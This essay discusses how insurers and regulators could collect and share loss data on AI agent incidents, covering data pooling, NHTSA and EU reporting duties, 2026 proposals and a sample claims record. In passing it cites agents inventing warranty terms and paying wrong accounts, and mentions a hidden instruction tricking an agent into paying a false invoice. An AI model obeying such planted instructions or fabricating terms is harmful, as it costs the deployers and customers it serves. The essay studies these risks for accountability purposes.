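An insurer that knows which agents rarely cause claims can offer their deployers a low price and leave the others to its rivals. It would lose that advantage by sharing its data. Trout and colleagues argue that the advantage is worth less for AI because loss data goes out of date within months. That weakens the case for keeping old claims private, but it also makes pooled data less useful unless insurers contribute quickly. The largest insurer would still give away the most data and learn the least from others, while a newcomer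 with no claims of its own could use everyone else's.

Reinsurers may be able to break this deadlock by covering only insurers that use a standard claims format. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to encourage such a format.

American insurers can pool their loss data because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it. Agreeing on policy wording or minimum security requirements is legally riskier. AI developers could not rely on the exemption if they pooled their own incident logs, because they are not insurers.

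Another obstacle is that companies often settle out of court and keep the terms confidential. The anaesthetists got around this by recording the cost without the names, but the size of a large claim can reveal who was involved. If only one hospital has ever settled an agent claim for $40 million, removing its name doesn't hide its identity. A database could publish these losses in broad bands, such as "over $10 million".

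The cause of an incident is the hardest information to collect, because lawyers who manage cyber incidents sometimes keep investigators' findings out of writing. In 2020 a federal court gave them another reason when it ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it over a data breach its investigators' report on the breach. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information.

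Agents' activity logs might make this easier, because they record what happened even if nobody writes a report. However, a log shows that an agent sent $50,000 to the wrong account but not why, and a deployer worried about lawsuits can delete its logs after a week. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured investigation report before they settle a major claim. Policyholders would be more willing to produce one if courts could not use it against them, but victims would then lose evidence they may need. A fair rule would therefore protect the report but give both sides access to the logs.

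### What companies must report without an insurer

Governments can also collect reports directly from companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the agency's crash-reporting order for automated vehicles. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a person outside a car. Operators of driverless cars must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed away within five days, and many minor crashes monthly. A claim or a lawsuit counts as notice of a crash, so a company can't wait for a court to decide who was at fault. The agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking roughly two hours.

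NHTSA designed the order to find defects, not to compare companies. In May 2026 it declined requests to add mileage and near misses because of the extra work for companies. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to ask for these additions.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that companies may withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Researchers need these details to learn from a crash. The order also depends on companies finding out about crashes. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators called after a month. Ford's system for collecting data from cars was not built to report crashes. According to NHTSA,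 some companies have confused driver assistance with full automation in their reports.

Carmakers have a separate reporting duty that produces something closer to a claims database. Congress created it in 2000, after tyre failures on Ford Explorers killed many people. Every quarter, large manufacturers must tell NHTSA about each claim that blames a death or injury on a possible defect, including the model, the date and the part allegedly at fault. The same duty for model providers would bring together claims that are now spread across many deployers' insurers. But people can still miss the pattern in claims that have been collected. General Motors did not recall cars with a faulty ignition switch until 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 claims for deaths.

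In Europe, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The rule aims to detect risks early, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The start date is less clear. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as applying to regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those defining which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that it has nothing to report yet.

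Even once the duty clearly applies, it will not cover most of the losses that insurers care about. An agent that pays the wrong supplier is unlikely to count as a high-risk system, and the payment is unlikely to count as a serious incident. Trout and colleagues add that much of the data will be visible only to regulators.

NASA has collected near misses for the aviation regulator since 1976 through the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives tens of thousands of reports a year from pilots and air traffic controllers. CSIS attributes this participation to a bargain in which NASA removes the names and the person reporting gets some protection from penalties. That protection matters to pilots because they could lose their licences. A shop that deploys an AI agent has no such licence, so it would need another reason to report, such as a lower premium.

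### The proposals of 2026

Trout and colleagues, like CSIS, want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency that sets technical standards, to host a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's. Companies should be more willing to report to NIST because it does not punish them. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to build a shared database that combines public reports with policyholders' data.

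Trout and colleagues and CSIS both think voluntary reports are not enough. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations, and want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. CSIS proposes a compulsory reporting track for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Reports would have a legal deadline and be protected from freedom-of-information requests and demands by opposing lawyers. A narrower Illinois law, signed in July 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

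Both groups argue that AI incidents are less sensitive than cyberattacks, since attackers gain nothing from learning that an agent invented a medical code. This is true of ordinary mistakes but not of incidents in which someone tricked an agent. A report explaining how a hidden instruction made an agent pay a false invoice, for example, would help other fraudsters, so the database would have to delay publishing such details until developers had fixed the weakness.

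A bigger problem is that the proposals focus on incidents and say little about collecting usage data. CSIS expects actuaries to estimate base rates once enough incidents have accumulated, but a rate also requires the number of tasks. Trout and colleagues list fields for a database, including the system, type of harm, estimated loss, cause and dates. They recommend tracking usage to set premiums but don't include it among these fields. Without it, the database would have the same weakness as the Closed Claims Project.

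### A minimum record for agent claims

A useful record could be short. The table fills one in for the shop's $3,000 warranty claim, with invented details.

| Field | What the insurer records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The agent, its developer, and the exact model version on the day of the mistake | Support agent, release 14, with the model version of 3 May |
| Task | What the agent was doing and what it had permission to do | Answering a warranty question; could refund up to $500 |
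| Exposure | How many tasks of this type that version handled for the deployer in the quarter | 250,000 customer questions |
| Cause | What went wrong, who judged it, and how certain they were | Model invented a warranty term; a reviewer read the log; probable |
| Loss | The amount demanded, the amount the insurer paid, and the reason for any refusal | $3,000 demanded, $2,000 paid after a $1,000 deductible |
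| Dates | When the mistake happened, and when the insurer heard of it and closed the claim | 4 May, 2 July, 15 September |
| Related claims | A shared number for claims that seem to come from the same fault | None so far |

Insurers would have to report exposure for every policy, including those without claims, because rates based only on policies with claims would be too high.

The insurer should send the agent's version, the task and the date of the mistake within days of hearing about a claim, then add the cause and the cost when the claim closes. The early entries would be incomplete, but waiting for claims to close would make the record as slow as the anaesthetists' record.

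A non-profit body like the Highway Loss Data Institute would be the best holder of the claims data. Insurers would fund it, and independent engineers would review the files, as anaesthetists did for the Closed Claims Project. An insurer such as AIUC would have a conflict of interest, and policyholders would be wary of a regulator that could fine them over what is in the files. NIST could set the format without holding the files.

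The body should publish claim rates by model version and type of task once it has enough claims for the rates to be reliable. Contributing insurers could see individual records without the deployers' names, and regulators could receive an alert when claims involving one version rose sharply. The anaesthetists could remove every name because any hospital could use their advice, but the model's name has to be public because only the provider can repair a faulty model and deployers need to know which models to avoid.

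Everyone involved could make their numbers look better. A developer could split each refund into five tasks, which would cut its claims per task by 80% without preventing any mistakes. Counting completed customer requests instead of tasks would prevent this, and the count should come from the model provider's logs, not the deployer's. A provider could give a model with many claims a new version number to clear its record, so each version's entry should also show the record of the version it replaced.

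Deployers could blame customers for an agent's mistakes. If an insurer accepts "user error" as the cause without checking, the agent can look safer than it is. Independent reviewers could catch this by rereading a random sample of claim files, but those files would not include claims that a deployer paid itself without telling the insurer. To find those, reviewers would have to compare the deployer's logs and refunds with the claims it reported, and the insurer could require this comparison as a condition of cover.

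Insurers could also withhold claims they found embarrassing or commercially useful. Trout and colleagues want insurers to give regulators totals for their AI policies, possibly including premiums and loss ratios. The body running the database could calculate each insurer's losses from those totals and compare them with the claims it had received. If an insurer reported $10 million of losses to regulators but submitted claims worth only $6 million, the body could deny that insurer access to the database until the rest arrived.
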